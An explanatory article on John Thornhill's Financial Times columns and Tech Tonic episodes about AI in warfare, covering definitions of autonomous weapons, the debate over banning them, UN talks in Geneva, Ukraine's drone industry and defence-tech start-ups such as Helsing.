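# John Thornhill's Financial Times columns on AI in warfare and autonomous weapons

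## Who is John Thornhill, and what has he written about AI in war?

John Thornhill is the innovation editor of the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper. He writes a weekly column on technology and presents the podcast *Tech Tonic*. Since 2016 he has written several times about the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), including lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without any further human decision once someone has activated them. Governments have discussed these systems in Geneva since the mid-2010s under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, wants a treaty against autonomous weapons.

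When Thornhill began writing about AI in war in 2016, he had to invent an example, a swarm of flying robots that hunts down Isis commanders in the Syrian city of Raqqa. In 2025 he visited Kyiv and watched Ukrainians make attack drones, which both sides in the war were using every day.

### From Moscow to the technology column

Thornhill covered Russia before he wrote about AI. He has a master's degree in Soviet politics from the London School of Economics and joined the FT as a graduate trainee in 1988, according to a conference biography, NGMF's *John Thornhill*. (A later episode of the podcast Media Focus gives the year as 1989.) He was a correspondent in Moscow in 1994 and was also the paper's bureau chief there. By the time of the conference, he had reported from 36 countries and interviewed 13 heads of state or government, including Vladimir Putin. He had also run the FT's Asian and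 European coverage, and he became deputy editor in September 2012.

When the FT created Thornhill's post of innovation editor in January 2016, the title referred mainly to innovation at the newspaper itself. According to The Drum's *Financial Times appoints first ever innovation editor to maximise digital presence* (2016), he was to oversee the global comment team and change how the paper commissioned and published opinion online. Lionel Barber, then the FT's editor, spoke of "the next generation of digital comment". The wider technology coverage grew from there. *Tech Tonic* apparently began that November, since the Financial Times' *Introducing FT Tech Tonic* gives the date as Wednesday 2 November, though without a year. Thornhill also runs the FT's Future Forum, according to his biography from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body on data and AI.

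He also founded Sifted, an FT-backed news site about European start-ups. Slush's *John Thornhill*, a speaker's page for a Helsinki technology conference, lists him as Sifted's editorial director. That job is relevant because much of his later work on war is about companies.

### The columns and broadcasts

Most of Thornhill's columns are behind the FT's paywall, so an account of his views on war has to rely on the freely available material, which is a long extract from a 2016 column, reposted by the British disarmament group the Acronym Institute, and the FT's notes for his podcast episodes. The notes list guests and topics but are a poor guide to his views, since any questions in them are there to draw listeners. At a column a week, he must have written several hundred since 2016, and others may well be about war.

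In *Arguments against the use of such machines by armed forces are blurred*, Thornhill argued that the moral case against killer robots is clear enough in a philosophy seminar but much harder to make on a battlefield. The reposted column is undated, but its mentions of a warning AI researchers published "last July" (the open letter of July 2015) and of UN talks in Geneva "earlier this month" fit April 2016.

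For some time after that, Thornhill's podcast covered war mainly as cyberwar. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast FT Tech Tonic* lists about thirty interviews by him between April 2018 and April 2019, two of which deal with conflict. On 2 May 2018 Nicole Eagan, then chief executive of the British cyber-security company Darktrace, told him that criminals and states were using AI to wage a cyberwar inside corporate networks. On 17 October 2018 he interviewed David Sanger of the New York Times about *The Perfect Weapon*, Sanger's book on war and sabotage by computer. Going by the notes, neither interview was about autonomous weapons.

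Autonomous weapons came back on 16 August 2021, in an episode that Thornhill presented with Demetri Sevastopulo, the FT's US-China correspondent. The notes to the Financial Times' *AI with military characteristics* (2021) open with a simulated dogfight of the year before, in which an AI system beat a human fighter pilot. They go on to the worry that the United States had fallen behind China, and to the diplomacy over autonomous weapons. There were four guests:

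- Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary
- Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank whose estimate of spending on military robots Thornhill had cited in 2016
- Colonel Daniel Javorsek
- R. David Edelman, who works on AI and public policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)

MIT News has an undated notice that Edelman spoke to Thornhill about AI and the military. It probably refers to this episode rather than a separate interview.

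Then, in the spring of 2025, came a whole season on the subject. The trailer, the Financial Times' *Coming soon* (2025), went out on 15 April and announced two themes: how drones, robots and AI were changing the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and how defence-tech start-ups were taking on the established arms industry. (These are young companies, usually with venture capital behind them, that sell software, drones or other new weapons to armed forces.) Four episodes followed under the common title *Future weapons*:

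- 22 April 2025, *Future weapons: Ukraine's army of drones*. Thornhill visits Kyiv, sees how Ukrainians make their drones and considers what other countries might learn from the war.
- 22 April 2025, *Future weapons: The defence tech bros*. He hears from founders and investors in the United States, and the programme goes to El Segundo, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles where many such firms have gathered.
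- 29 April 2025, *Future weapons: Battlefield AI*. He talks about AI in Gaza with Nadim Nashif, who directs the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, Tal Mimran of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Hamutal Meridor, a co-founder of the Israeli start-up Kela, and Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London.
- 6 May 2025, *Future weapons: Rearming Europe*. He interviews Gundbert Scherf, a co-founder of Helsing, which the FT describes as Europe's most valuable defence-tech start-up.

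Companies turn up in all four, even the one on Gaza, which is perhaps what one would expect from the founder of Sifted.

Three FT articles are closely related to this season, but the FT's open summaries and reading lists don't name their authors, so they aren't evidence of Thornhill's views. "Ukraine is winning the drone start-up war" is on the reading list for the trailer and the Kyiv episode. *The Ukrainian drone pioneer racing Russia's military machine* (2025), a profile of the manufacturer Oleksandr Yakovenko, appeared on 11 May, five days after the last episode. The third is an interview with Torsten Reil, a founder of Helsing, which is linked in the notes to the episode where Thornhill interviews Scherf, another of its founders.

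### The loop, and what counts as an autonomous weapon

In his 2016 column, Thornhill complained of the "antiseptic prose" in which the arms industry classifies weapons by their autonomy. But everybody in the debate uses the industry's terms, and they mark a real difference in where a human stands in relation to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

Take a small drone with an explosive charge, and a truck on a road behind the front.

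With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. For example, a drone's software outlines a truck on a screen, and the operator looks at the picture, decides that the truck is military and orders the attack. If the operator does nothing, the drone does not attack.

With a human *on the loop*, a person supervises and can stop the attack. The software finds the truck, classifies it and starts the drone's dive without waiting for approval, and the drone hits the truck unless the supervisor intervenes. A supervisor who sees that the truck is an ambulance can call the drone off if the radio link works and the supervisor is quick enough.

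With the human *out of the loop*, no person takes part after launch. The crew load a description of the vehicles they want to destroy, mark out an area on a map and launch the drone. Nobody looks at the target before the drone strikes it, or can call the drone back.

The drone may well be the same in each case, with the same camera and charge. By the definition given at the start, it is an autonomous weapon in the second case as well as the third, because it attacks without anyone having decided that it should hit this truck; the supervisor can only veto the attack. Such weapons have existed for longer than the term suggests. Many warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and when too many arrive at once for a person to handle, the operator can switch the gun to automatic and stay ready to override it. In 2016, Thornhill mentioned antimissile systems among the robots with limited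 autonomy that armies already had. Campaigners are alarmed by machines that have the same freedom but roam about and attack people.

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person watches the video, picks the target and flies the drone into it. Thornhill gave the large American Predator drones as an example of a human in the loop, since the aircraft may identify a target but a person still has to press the button. When he went to Kyiv, most of the "drone war" in Ukraine was fought with remotely piloted drones. The Financial Times' notes to that episode refer to "remote-controlled flying machines".

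A remotely piloted drone depends on its radio link. If the enemy jams the signal, the pilot loses the picture and usually the drone. An autonomous weapon can in theory work without a constant link. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* lists this among the main military attractions of such weapons, along with speed and the saving of scarce soldiers. Terminal guidance falls between the two. The pilot finds a target, such as a truck, and locks on to it, and software then steers the drone through the last stretch, often after the link has gone.

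The length of that last stretch matters. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from CSIS, another Washington think-tank, found that recognition software had extended the range at which a drone can lock on from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two in good conditions. It also found that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, so the military case for it is strong. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds, one kilometre in 36 seconds, and two kilometres in over a minute, which is long enough for a bus to pull in beside the truck. A human still chose the target, so this is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, but the longer range means more time passes between that choice and the strike.

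In April 2026 the trade news site DroneXL (2026) reported that a firm called Odd Systems was testing drones that fly their own route and strike targets from a pre-loaded database, with no operator after mission planning. A digital fence limits their attacks to a set zone and is meant to protect civilians and the soldiers who launched the drones. Inside that zone, however, a civilian truck's safety depends entirely on the software distinguishing it from a military one.

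Many would put an attack three months later in the same class. On 6 July 2026, according to Luke Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026), a group of Russian drones flew at the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia outside their operators' control. Their developers had trained the software to target fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside three civilians who were running for shelter, killing all three. Moffett, who wrote the book *Algorithms of War*, calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. Whether that label fits depends on who chose the canisters. If Russian planners had picked out the petrol station beforehand and the software only steered the drones there, the attack was closer to a long terminal guidance run. Moffett's complaint that the attackers treated all fuel canisters as targets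 suggests that the software chose them.

AI can also help choose targets without controlling a weapon. An AI targeting aid proposes people or places to attack and leaves the formal decision to a human. In the truck example, it might search phone records and drone footage overnight and put the truck on a list. An officer would approve the list in the morning, and an ordinary pilot would carry out the strike with an ordinary missile. The best-known examples are Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza. Officially, a human approves each attack, so neither system is an autonomous weapon. Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026), in *AI*, a study of the industry behind such systems, report critics' objection that the human check is often a formality lasting a few seconds. An officer who approves every attack that quickly still meets the definition's requirement, but may not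 have assessed whether any of the attacks were justified.

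## Should killer robots be banned, and can they be?

Thornhill's April 2016 column begins with an imagined case in which autonomous weapons look attractive. A US-led coalition closing in on Raqqa, then the Syrian stronghold of Isis, releases a swarm of flying robots over the city. The robots recognise the faces of senior Isis commanders and kill them, and the organisation collapses with few deaths among allied soldiers or civilians. "Who would not think that a good use of technology?" Thornhill asks. He answers that quite a lot of people would not, including many of the experts who know most about how to build it.

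The comparison is fair because the coalition was going to attack Raqqa anyway. It took the city in 2017 with air strikes and artillery, which killed more than 1,600 civilians, according to Amnesty International and the monitoring group Airwars. But the swarm in the column saves lives because Thornhill assumes it works. If the robots scanned 200,000 faces and the software mistook one civilian in 10,000 for a commander, they would attack 20 of the wrong people, with nobody watching who could stop them. Somebody would also have to fight the remaining Isis soldiers if, unlike those in the column, they kept fighting after their leaders died.

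### The case for a ban

The experts Thornhill had in mind had signed an open letter that AI researchers presented on 28 July 2015 at a conference in Buenos Aires. They thought armies could deploy such weapons within years rather than decades, and they worried most about the price. Factories could mass-produce autonomous weapons cheaply, unlike nuclear weapons, so the signatories expected them to become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", which terrorists, dictators and warlords would buy on the black market. The researchers wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Many campaigners and states want the law to require meaningful human control, which means enough human judgement over each use of force to make someone responsible for it.

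Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also signed the letter, which helped publicize it. Pattillo (2015), in *Media Coverage on Killer Robots*, listed 1,821 articles that the letter had generated by late August, including an FT news report. The FT's unsigned editorials apparently supported a ban too, since Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped publish the letter, named the paper's editorial pages among a ban's supporters in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*. Editorials give the paper's view, not Thornhill's, and his column nine months later was more doubtful.

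Thornhill wrote that the main argument for a ban was moral. He quoted Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines and later became a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She found autonomous weapons more terrifying than nuclear arms, and asked where humanity was going if people thought it acceptable to cede the power of life and death to a machine. Her objection doesn't depend on how well the machine performs, so she could accept that the Raqqa swarm would never mistake a face and still oppose it. The scenario does suggest, though, what might be lost by following her principle.

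He also listed three practical worries, in the form of questions that he left open.

Armies would probably go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers died. But remotely piloted drones also keep a government's soldiers out of danger, so a ban on autonomous weapons would leave most of that temptation in place.

Concern about how to stop such weapons from spreading has grown since 2016. In a World Economic Forum article, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) pointed out that open-source AI and light processors can turn a photographer's drone into an autonomous weapon. Once someone has adapted the software, he argued, there is no practical way to stop the code from spreading. He wanted states to agree on measures that would at least prevent armed groups from converting civilian drones in very large numbers. Cost has been some protection. An article in Novaya Gazeta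 Europe (2025) put the price of a powerful AI chip at up to $50,000, far too much for a drone that flies once, but predicted that the smartphone industry would bring that down quickly. Simpler recognition software already runs on cheap drones in Ukraine.

In *Killer robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmer didn't pick the victims, the commander may have had no way to foresee the choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. One possible reply is to hold commanders legally liable for whatever they release. Sparrow would find that unfair to them, but it might make them careful.

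### Where the boundary blurs

Thornhill doubted that the moral case would hold up in combat. As evidence, he noted that armies already used robots with limited autonomy to dispose of bombs, clear mines and shoot down missiles. He also cited a forecast by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which supported the spread of such machines, that the world would spend $7.5bn a year on military robots by 2018, about a sixth of the amount forecast for commercial and industrial robots.

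This argument is weak, because nobody wants to ban a robot that digs up mines, and growing budgets are not evidence of where a moral line lies. His next example, the Predator drone, is better. He wrote that the human decision to press the button can be agonising, since an important target may have civilians around it. The Acronym Institute's repost ends there, with the first level of autonomy, so the free text includes his doubt about the moral case but not any verdict on a ban. In his freely available work since then, he seems to have returned to arms control only in the 2021 podcast, and the notes to that episode mention the diplomacy without giving his opinion.

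Others had already debated this blurred boundary in more detail. In 2015 the philosopher Jai Galliott objected that armies had long possessed weapons of the kind the researchers wanted to ban, such as the Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects Australian warships. Walsh replied in The Conversation that the Phalanx is defensive and that the letter was only about offensive weapons. But in the same article he described the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot in the demilitarised zone. According to Walsh, in its automatic mode it will identify and kill people up to four kilometres away unless they clearly raise their hands. The robot guards a border, so it is presumably defensive too, but it is also very close to what campaigners fear. Walsh's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons therefore doesn't separate it from the Phalanx, as he needed it to.

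The Harop, an Israeli drone, is a harder case still because it can search for enemy radar and attack it unaided, or a crew can fly it remotely at anything its cameras show. An inspector looking at one on the ground could not tell how its owners intended to use it. CNAS's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* reports that Azerbaijan probably flew it remotely in 2016, and that Israel may have let it find and attack targets on its own in Syria. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted it among 49 systems in service in 2017 that could find and attack targets without a human.

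All this counts against a broad ban. A treaty that outlawed autonomy in weapons would cover the Phalanx, and no navy would accept it. But states have written workable bans despite blurred boundaries before. In 1995 they used the CCW to outlaw lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban doesn't cover the lasers soldiers still use to measure distances and guide bombs, even though some of those can damage eyes. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2015) proposed that process as a model for autonomous weapons. Walsh noted that China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before the ban took effect, and that in 2015 nobody was using them on any battlefield.

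The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended a narrow ban of this sort since 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users can't adequately predict, and limit the rest. The Phalanx would stay legal, and a Harop hunting for radar probably would too, within limits. The Raqqa swarm and the sentry robot in automatic mode would be banned.

Campaigners have also tried to define the ban by what people do instead of by type of machine. In *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, CCW Annual Meeting*, Wareham (2015), the coordinator of the campaign, which then had more than 55 member groups, called for a ban on weapons that select targets and use force without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch (2016), a founder of the campaign, described the problem as weapons without meaningful human control over individual attacks.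 This approach would allow a Harop to be used with a pilot but ban its use when it hunts by itself.

The Raqqa swarm shows a problem with that approach. Officers would have drawn up the list of commanders, so a human chose whom to kill and the software only had to find them. A general could call that meaningful control. The campaign would disagree, since it wants human control over every attack, and no person would have looked at the man in the street before the robot killed him. They differ over when a human has to exercise judgement, and the phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't specify that unless a treaty defines it. Unlike a ban on a class of weapons, though, a rule about human control could also cover software that only proposes targets.

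Some opponents of a ban preferred regulation. Simpson, a philosopher and former Royal Marine, replied to the researchers' letter in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* and wanted serious effort to go into domestic and international arms control. *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (2018), an article on the World Economic Forum's site, relied more on states' own controls. It argued that states that develop weapons responsibly already control them in many ways, and that some of the governments calling for a ban neither intended to build such weapons nor were able to. Both claims may well be true, but the researchers were worried about irresponsible states.

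Perhaps the most serious objection now is that a ban comes too late. Armies at war have strong reasons to want drones that work without a radio link, and the Novaya Gazeta Europe article concluded that a meaningful treaty was unlikely and that countries should prepare for a world with such weapons. Walsh answered this objection in 2015 by pointing out that armies had anti-personnel mines long before the treaty against them, and that governments had destroyed 46 million since the treaty. He argued that the stigma of a ban limited a weapon's use even where countries ignored the ban. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving it because they feared Russia.

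### What the United States had forsworn

Thornhill wrote that the United States had "broadly forsworn" the use of offensive autonomous weapons. That overstates American policy, which the Pentagon set out in Directive 3000.09 in 2012. Robillard's *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us* quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is the usual one and includes weapons that a human supervisor can override. Under the directive, supervised weapons that defend a ship or base could go through the ordinary approval channels if they did not select people as targets. Senior officials had to approve most other lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before they entered service.

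So the Pentagon had added a hurdle that a developer with enough support could clear. In the month of Thornhill's column, American diplomats told the Geneva meeting that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of such weapons, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2016). Thornhill was not alone in his reading, though. Walsh had listed the US Department of Defense among the supporters of a ban, "for the time being".

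The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the double approval and the requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats had preferred that wording to "meaningful human control" in 2016. Neither version of the directive requires a person to approve each attack.

British policy has a similar gap. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence ruled out weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement". In some contexts that might mean approving every strike, and in others only deciding where and when to launch. By 2026 people in Britain were openly discussing strikes that no human approves, in which the drone would have to make the moral decision. The reading list in *Autonomous AI warfare* (Dix, 2026) includes two Guardian articles from 3 June, one on whether autonomous killer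 drones can "take morality onboard" and one on David Omand, a former head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and a moral code for AI weapons. That autumn the new government stepped up its plans for military AI, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argued in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that those plans needed restraints.

### Ten years in Geneva

Ninety-four countries attended the April 2016 talks, an informal meeting of experts with no authority to draw up an agreement. Thornhill described it as a meeting of "94 military powers aiming to draw up an international agreement", though one of the countries, Costa Rica, has no army. After five days, Wareham reported, the delegates recommended that states "may decide to establish" a formal group, which would explore "possible recommendations on options".

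The positions were already fairly clear, except for those of China and Russia, whose delegates mostly reacted to what others said. Fourteen states supported a ban. The United States spoke of greater precision and fewer civilian casualties, and Israel also saw military and humanitarian benefits. The Netherlands opposed deploying weapons without meaningful human control but could not support a moratorium. Many governments, including those of the United States, Russia, Britain and Israel, agreed that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The German chairman, Michael Biontino, got everyone to accept the phrase "appropriate human involvement", which Wareham called awkward.

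States created the formal group that December, and it has met since 2017. Progress was slow mainly because the CCW works by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. Campaigners had seen this in 1996, when the CCW produced only weak rules on landmines. Canada then took the subject outside the CCW and had a treaty within about a year. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW failed again in 2006. In 2016 Wareham was already pointing to that route and warning against a long process with a weak result or none.

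Governments have since tested support outside the CCW but have not negotiated there. Austria hosted 144 states at a conference in Vienna in April 2024, where its foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called this the "Oppenheimer moment" of the present generation. No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2023 it voted 152 to four for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, and a year later it voted 166 to three for further consultations. Russia opposed both. The United States supported both, then voted against the next resolution in 2025.

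The CCW states, by then numbering 128, met again in November 2026. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Diplomats spent the last night arguing over a handful of words and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

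The countries at the Geneva talks agreed to keep talking and to develop new rules within two years. They left open whether the rules will be legally binding, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, notes that they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Supporters of binding rules had also asked for a short timetable, and the two-year deadline partly meets that request. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss chairman, called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", which seems about right.

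Many more governments favour binding rules now than in 2016, though such rules may fall short of a ban. But the split described in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) has lasted. Most states want a binding agreement, while those with the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant. Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to leave the CCW, as they did over mines. A hundred governments could probably write a strict treaty that way in a couple of years, but it would bind few of the countries most likely to build the weapons. It would have to influence the rest through stigma and pressure on the companies that supply them.

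## What did he learn from Ukraine and the defence start-ups?

The Financial Times' notes to Thornhill's Kyiv episode call the war in Ukraine "the world's first fully fledged drone war", in which both sides use drones to carry supplies and watch the enemy as well as to attack. The notes don't list the lessons he drew for other countries or name anyone he met, so evidence on what can be learned from the war has to come mostly from others who have looked at the same industry.

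Ian Birrell, a British journalist, toured workshops in Kyiv in May 2025, soon after Thornhill. In *Inside a secret Ukrainian drone factory*, he describes how a 26-year-old co-founder showed him round a warren of rooms where workers layered carbon fibre, compressed it in vacuum packs and spray-painted it. One drone had 31 stickers on its fuselage, 23 for test flights and eight for combat missions.

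### Millions of cheap drones

Ukraine had about ten drone manufacturers before the war and now has several hundred, according to Daily Maverick (2026). Citing the Council on Foreign Relations, it reports that they were making about 4.5 million drones a year by 2025, or 12,000 a day, and that the target for 2026 is seven million. OSW (2025), a Warsaw think-tank on eastern Europe, found that the sector earned up to 100bn hryvnias (roughly $2.5bn) in 2024 and made a net profit of more than 13.8bn hryvnias. Yet early in the war the army's drone units were short of money, and public fundraising largely filled the gap.

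Most of these drones are small and very cheap. Noahpinion's *All non-drone militaries are obsolete* quotes the Ukrainian entrepreneur Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who says one costs $400 to $500. By his figures, an artillery shell costs about $4,000 and a German tank perhaps $5m, so an army could buy 10,000 drones for the price of the tank. Azhnyuk sells guidance software to drone makers, so he is hardly neutral, but the drones would still be cheap even if his figures were wrong by a factor of three.

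The United States has started to buy in the same way. The Pentagon's $1.1bn programme for cheap one-way attack drones includes two Ukrainian companies, one of which is General Cherry.

Azhnyuk's comparison leaves out the drones that miss, however. Many do, and jamming is a large part of the reason.

### How jamming leads to autonomy

The pilot of a small attack drone wears video goggles and needs two radio links, one to send commands to the drone and one to bring back the picture. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer on the target has a great advantage. If the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and a truck carrying a jammer is 100 metres from it, the jammer is 100 times closer. If both transmit with the same power, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 10,000 times stronger than the pilot's. The drone also has to fly low to attack, and hills and trees then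 block much of the remaining signal. So the pilot tends to lose control in the last few seconds of the attack.

According to Martins in *The successes and failures of the Ukrainian drone industry*, Ukraine took an early lead with cheap commercial drones, and Russia responded with rapid advances in jamming, which Ukraine largely overcame. Russia then introduced drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so cannot be jammed. Ukraine scoffed at the idea at first but later copied it.

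The cable weakens the argument that jamming makes autonomous weapons inevitable, because it solves the jamming problem and leaves a human in full control until impact. The argument still has some force because the spool is heavy, the cable can snag or break, the drone can't fly further than the cable's length, and it still needs a pilot for the whole flight.

Terminal guidance is the other answer. WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, watched The Fourth Law, Azhnyuk's company, test its system on an old Lada. The operator flew a small drone towards the car and locked on to it, and a marker on the screen turned from green to red. The software then flew the drone, correcting its course and diving at the car. Just before impact the operator took back control to save the Lada for the next test, which would not have been possible at the front with the link jammed.

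This guidance makes up for a lack of skill as well as a lost signal. UNITED24 Media, a state-backed Ukrainian outlet, reports, citing Forces News figures, that the guidance makes even inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. If one $500 drone in five reaches its target, each hit costs $2,500 in drones. If four in five do, each hit costs $625 plus the guidance equipment and takes a quarter as many flights. An army short of money and pilots will find that hard to turn down. The software can lock on to people as well as vehicles.

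Software that chooses the target is a fairly short technical step from there, because a system that can recognise a truck well enough to follow it through a dive can also search for trucks. The pressure to take that step comes from how far the drone must fly without a link. The pilot can pick the target first if jamming affects only the last few hundred metres. But if it affects the whole route, nobody can look at the target when the drone arrives, so the crew must either choose it before launch, which works for a fuel depot but not for a truck that may have moved, or leave the choice to the software.

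Armies have reasons besides jamming to want autonomous drones. UnHerd notes that drone pilots near the front are open to attack, and a country that builds seven million drones a year may well run out of pilots to fly them.

Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2025, about 150 a day, according to Just Security. Each cost up to $50,000, far less than the missile a Western army would normally fire at it. Ukraine already spends an estimated 40% of its GDP on the war and could not afford to copy expensive foreign air defences, so it developed cheap interceptor drones of its own. Interceptors are probably the least troubling use of autonomy, because their targets are machines with nobody on board. But the companies that improve interceptor software can sell much of it for other uses.

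### How far autonomy had gone by 2026

When Thornhill visited Kyiv, the software was still fairly limited. The CSIS study concluded in early 2025 that autonomy was not yet present on the Ukrainian battlefield, mainly because the AI was not good enough. It used the American military's demanding definition, under which a system must pursue its goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Even following a target was a problem, since according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* the drones could not reliably hit anything that moved.

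Two drone developers with Ukraine's National Guard described what did work in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. One, who goes by "Jack", called it "task-level autonomy", meaning software that tracks a target, helps to navigate, locks on by camera and steers the final approach. The other, "Walrus", said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely, and expected that to change within 18 months. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, went further and predicted that by 2027 armies would have "fully or partially" removed humans from decisions about which targets to engage, though the word "partially" makes this prediction rather hard to disprove.

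By 2026 drones with some autonomy were routine in the war, and many ran on hobbyists' computers such as the Raspberry Pi, according to *Ukranian Drones*, a reposted press report. Kramer's New York Times report, *Enter the killer robots*, follows Ukraine's 35-year-old defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as he walks past the latest inventions. In April 2026 Odd Systems was testing software that finds its own targets, and Russia may have used such software in the July attack on Zaporizhzhia.

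Ukrainian officials have generally said that a person still decides whether to strike, but this appears to be more a custom than a rule. CSIS found that Ukraine had no definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy, and that its armed forces used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. An order to keep humans in control of autonomous systems would be hard to interpret in an army that also calls ordinary remotely piloted drones autonomous.

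### Helsing's case for building them

Thornhill covered American start-ups earlier in the season, then interviewed Gundbert Scherf of Helsing, a German firm that began in 2021 with military software and now also makes drones.

The Financial Times' notes to the interview describe its subject as European security and what technology should contribute to it, at a time when Europe was spending more on defence and was less sure of American help. The notes don't indicate whether Thornhill pressed Scherf on autonomy or on who would decide to fire. There is also no sign that he conducted the FT's interview with Torsten Reil, Scherf's co-founder.

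Helsing argues in *Dedication To Mission*, a statement on its website, that open societies that care about ethics cannot leave advanced defence technology to others. It says elected governments should control the ethical decisions and trade-offs involved, and that they need technology they can understand and audit.

This argument has some merit. Whoever writes the software for an attack drone has to decide what it does when the link fails, how certain it must be that it has identified a truck correctly, and how long an operator has to call it off. A government that buys a finished system from abroad may never find out what the maker decided. Helsing also admits, as a purely promotional statement would not, that how good a check a human in the loop provides depends on conditions such as the person's workload and tiredness, the design of the screen and how reliable the AI seems.

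But a country could accept the argument that democracies should have their own defence software industry and still buy only drones that wait for a person's approval before attacking. Any government that distrusts its rivals, including Russia's and China's, could make the same argument, so it gives no reason to expect the race to stop at any point. It also relies on elected governments to set the limits, but American and British policy both leave a good deal of room for weapons that attack without anyone approving the strike.

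Helsing's own product shows how much the wording matters. When the company launched its HX-2 attack drone in December 2024, it said the drone could search for and attack targets without a continuous data connection, and that a human would stay "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. A drone with a human only on the loop is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. It is also hard to see how a supervisor could stop an attack once the connection is lost. Helsing might reply that the operator makes the critical decisions before then, which would make the HX-2 a long-range form of terminal guidance. It would have been good to ask Scherf whether that is the case.

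### The sellers' interest

Ned Baker, an executive at Helsing, told the FT in May 2025 that AI on the battlefield would be as important as the invention of gunpowder, machine guns and tanks, and that militaries large and small wanted drones equipped with it, according to Fakti's *Ukraine's aggressive use of autonomous drones is accelerating the development of AI* (2025). He may be right, but people who sell AI weapons have an obvious reason to call them necessary. In June, investors led by the fund of Daniel Ek, the founder of Spotify, put €600m into Helsing. The company held its first press day in July, according to Resilience Media's *How Helsing Sees the World* (2025), so outsiders had little chance to examine its claims before then.

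Reil himself warned of a bubble in defence technology that October. His warning is more credible than praise would have been, because he has an interest in a rising market. But his company had just raised €600m, so it had little to lose if investors grew wary of its smaller rivals.

Orders have arrived more slowly than investment. In the Financial Times' *Cost, speed and scale* (July 2026), an expert from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think-tank, said the big drone companies were "still on relatively small contracts", which made it hard for them to expand production. Buyers had some reason for caution. Early in 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on further orders of the HX-2 after problems in front-line tests, though Helsing disputed this account.

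This weakens the claim that Europe's safety depends on buying these products quickly, but it doesn't refute the moral case, which doesn't depend on one drone. The Ukrainian firms have competed on price and on how fast they can change a design after it fails. A European company with more money and better engineers might still lose to them on both.

### China and Taiwan

In the season's fifth and final episode, *Future weapons: Tomorrow's technology*, Thornhill talked to three FT colleagues: Sylvia Pfeifer, who covers industry, Ryan McMorrow, the deputy bureau chief in Beijing, and Demetri Sevastopulo, his co-presenter from 2021. The FT's notes list the topics as the effect of defence technology on geopolitics and the battlefield of the future, but not what any of the four concluded. One article linked to the episode is about China's lead over the United States in humanoid robots. Another reports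 a warning from the top American commander in the Indo-Pacific that the United States might lose its ability to defeat China in a war over Taiwan.

China already affects the drone war in Ukraine. Martins reports that some analysts thought Russia was pulling ahead in 2025, partly because new factories in the Urals had raised its output and partly because Chinese technology had made its drones better than Ukraine's. Soldiers had found a cheap Chinese decoy full of Chinese parts, whereas Russian drones had previously used mostly Western components.

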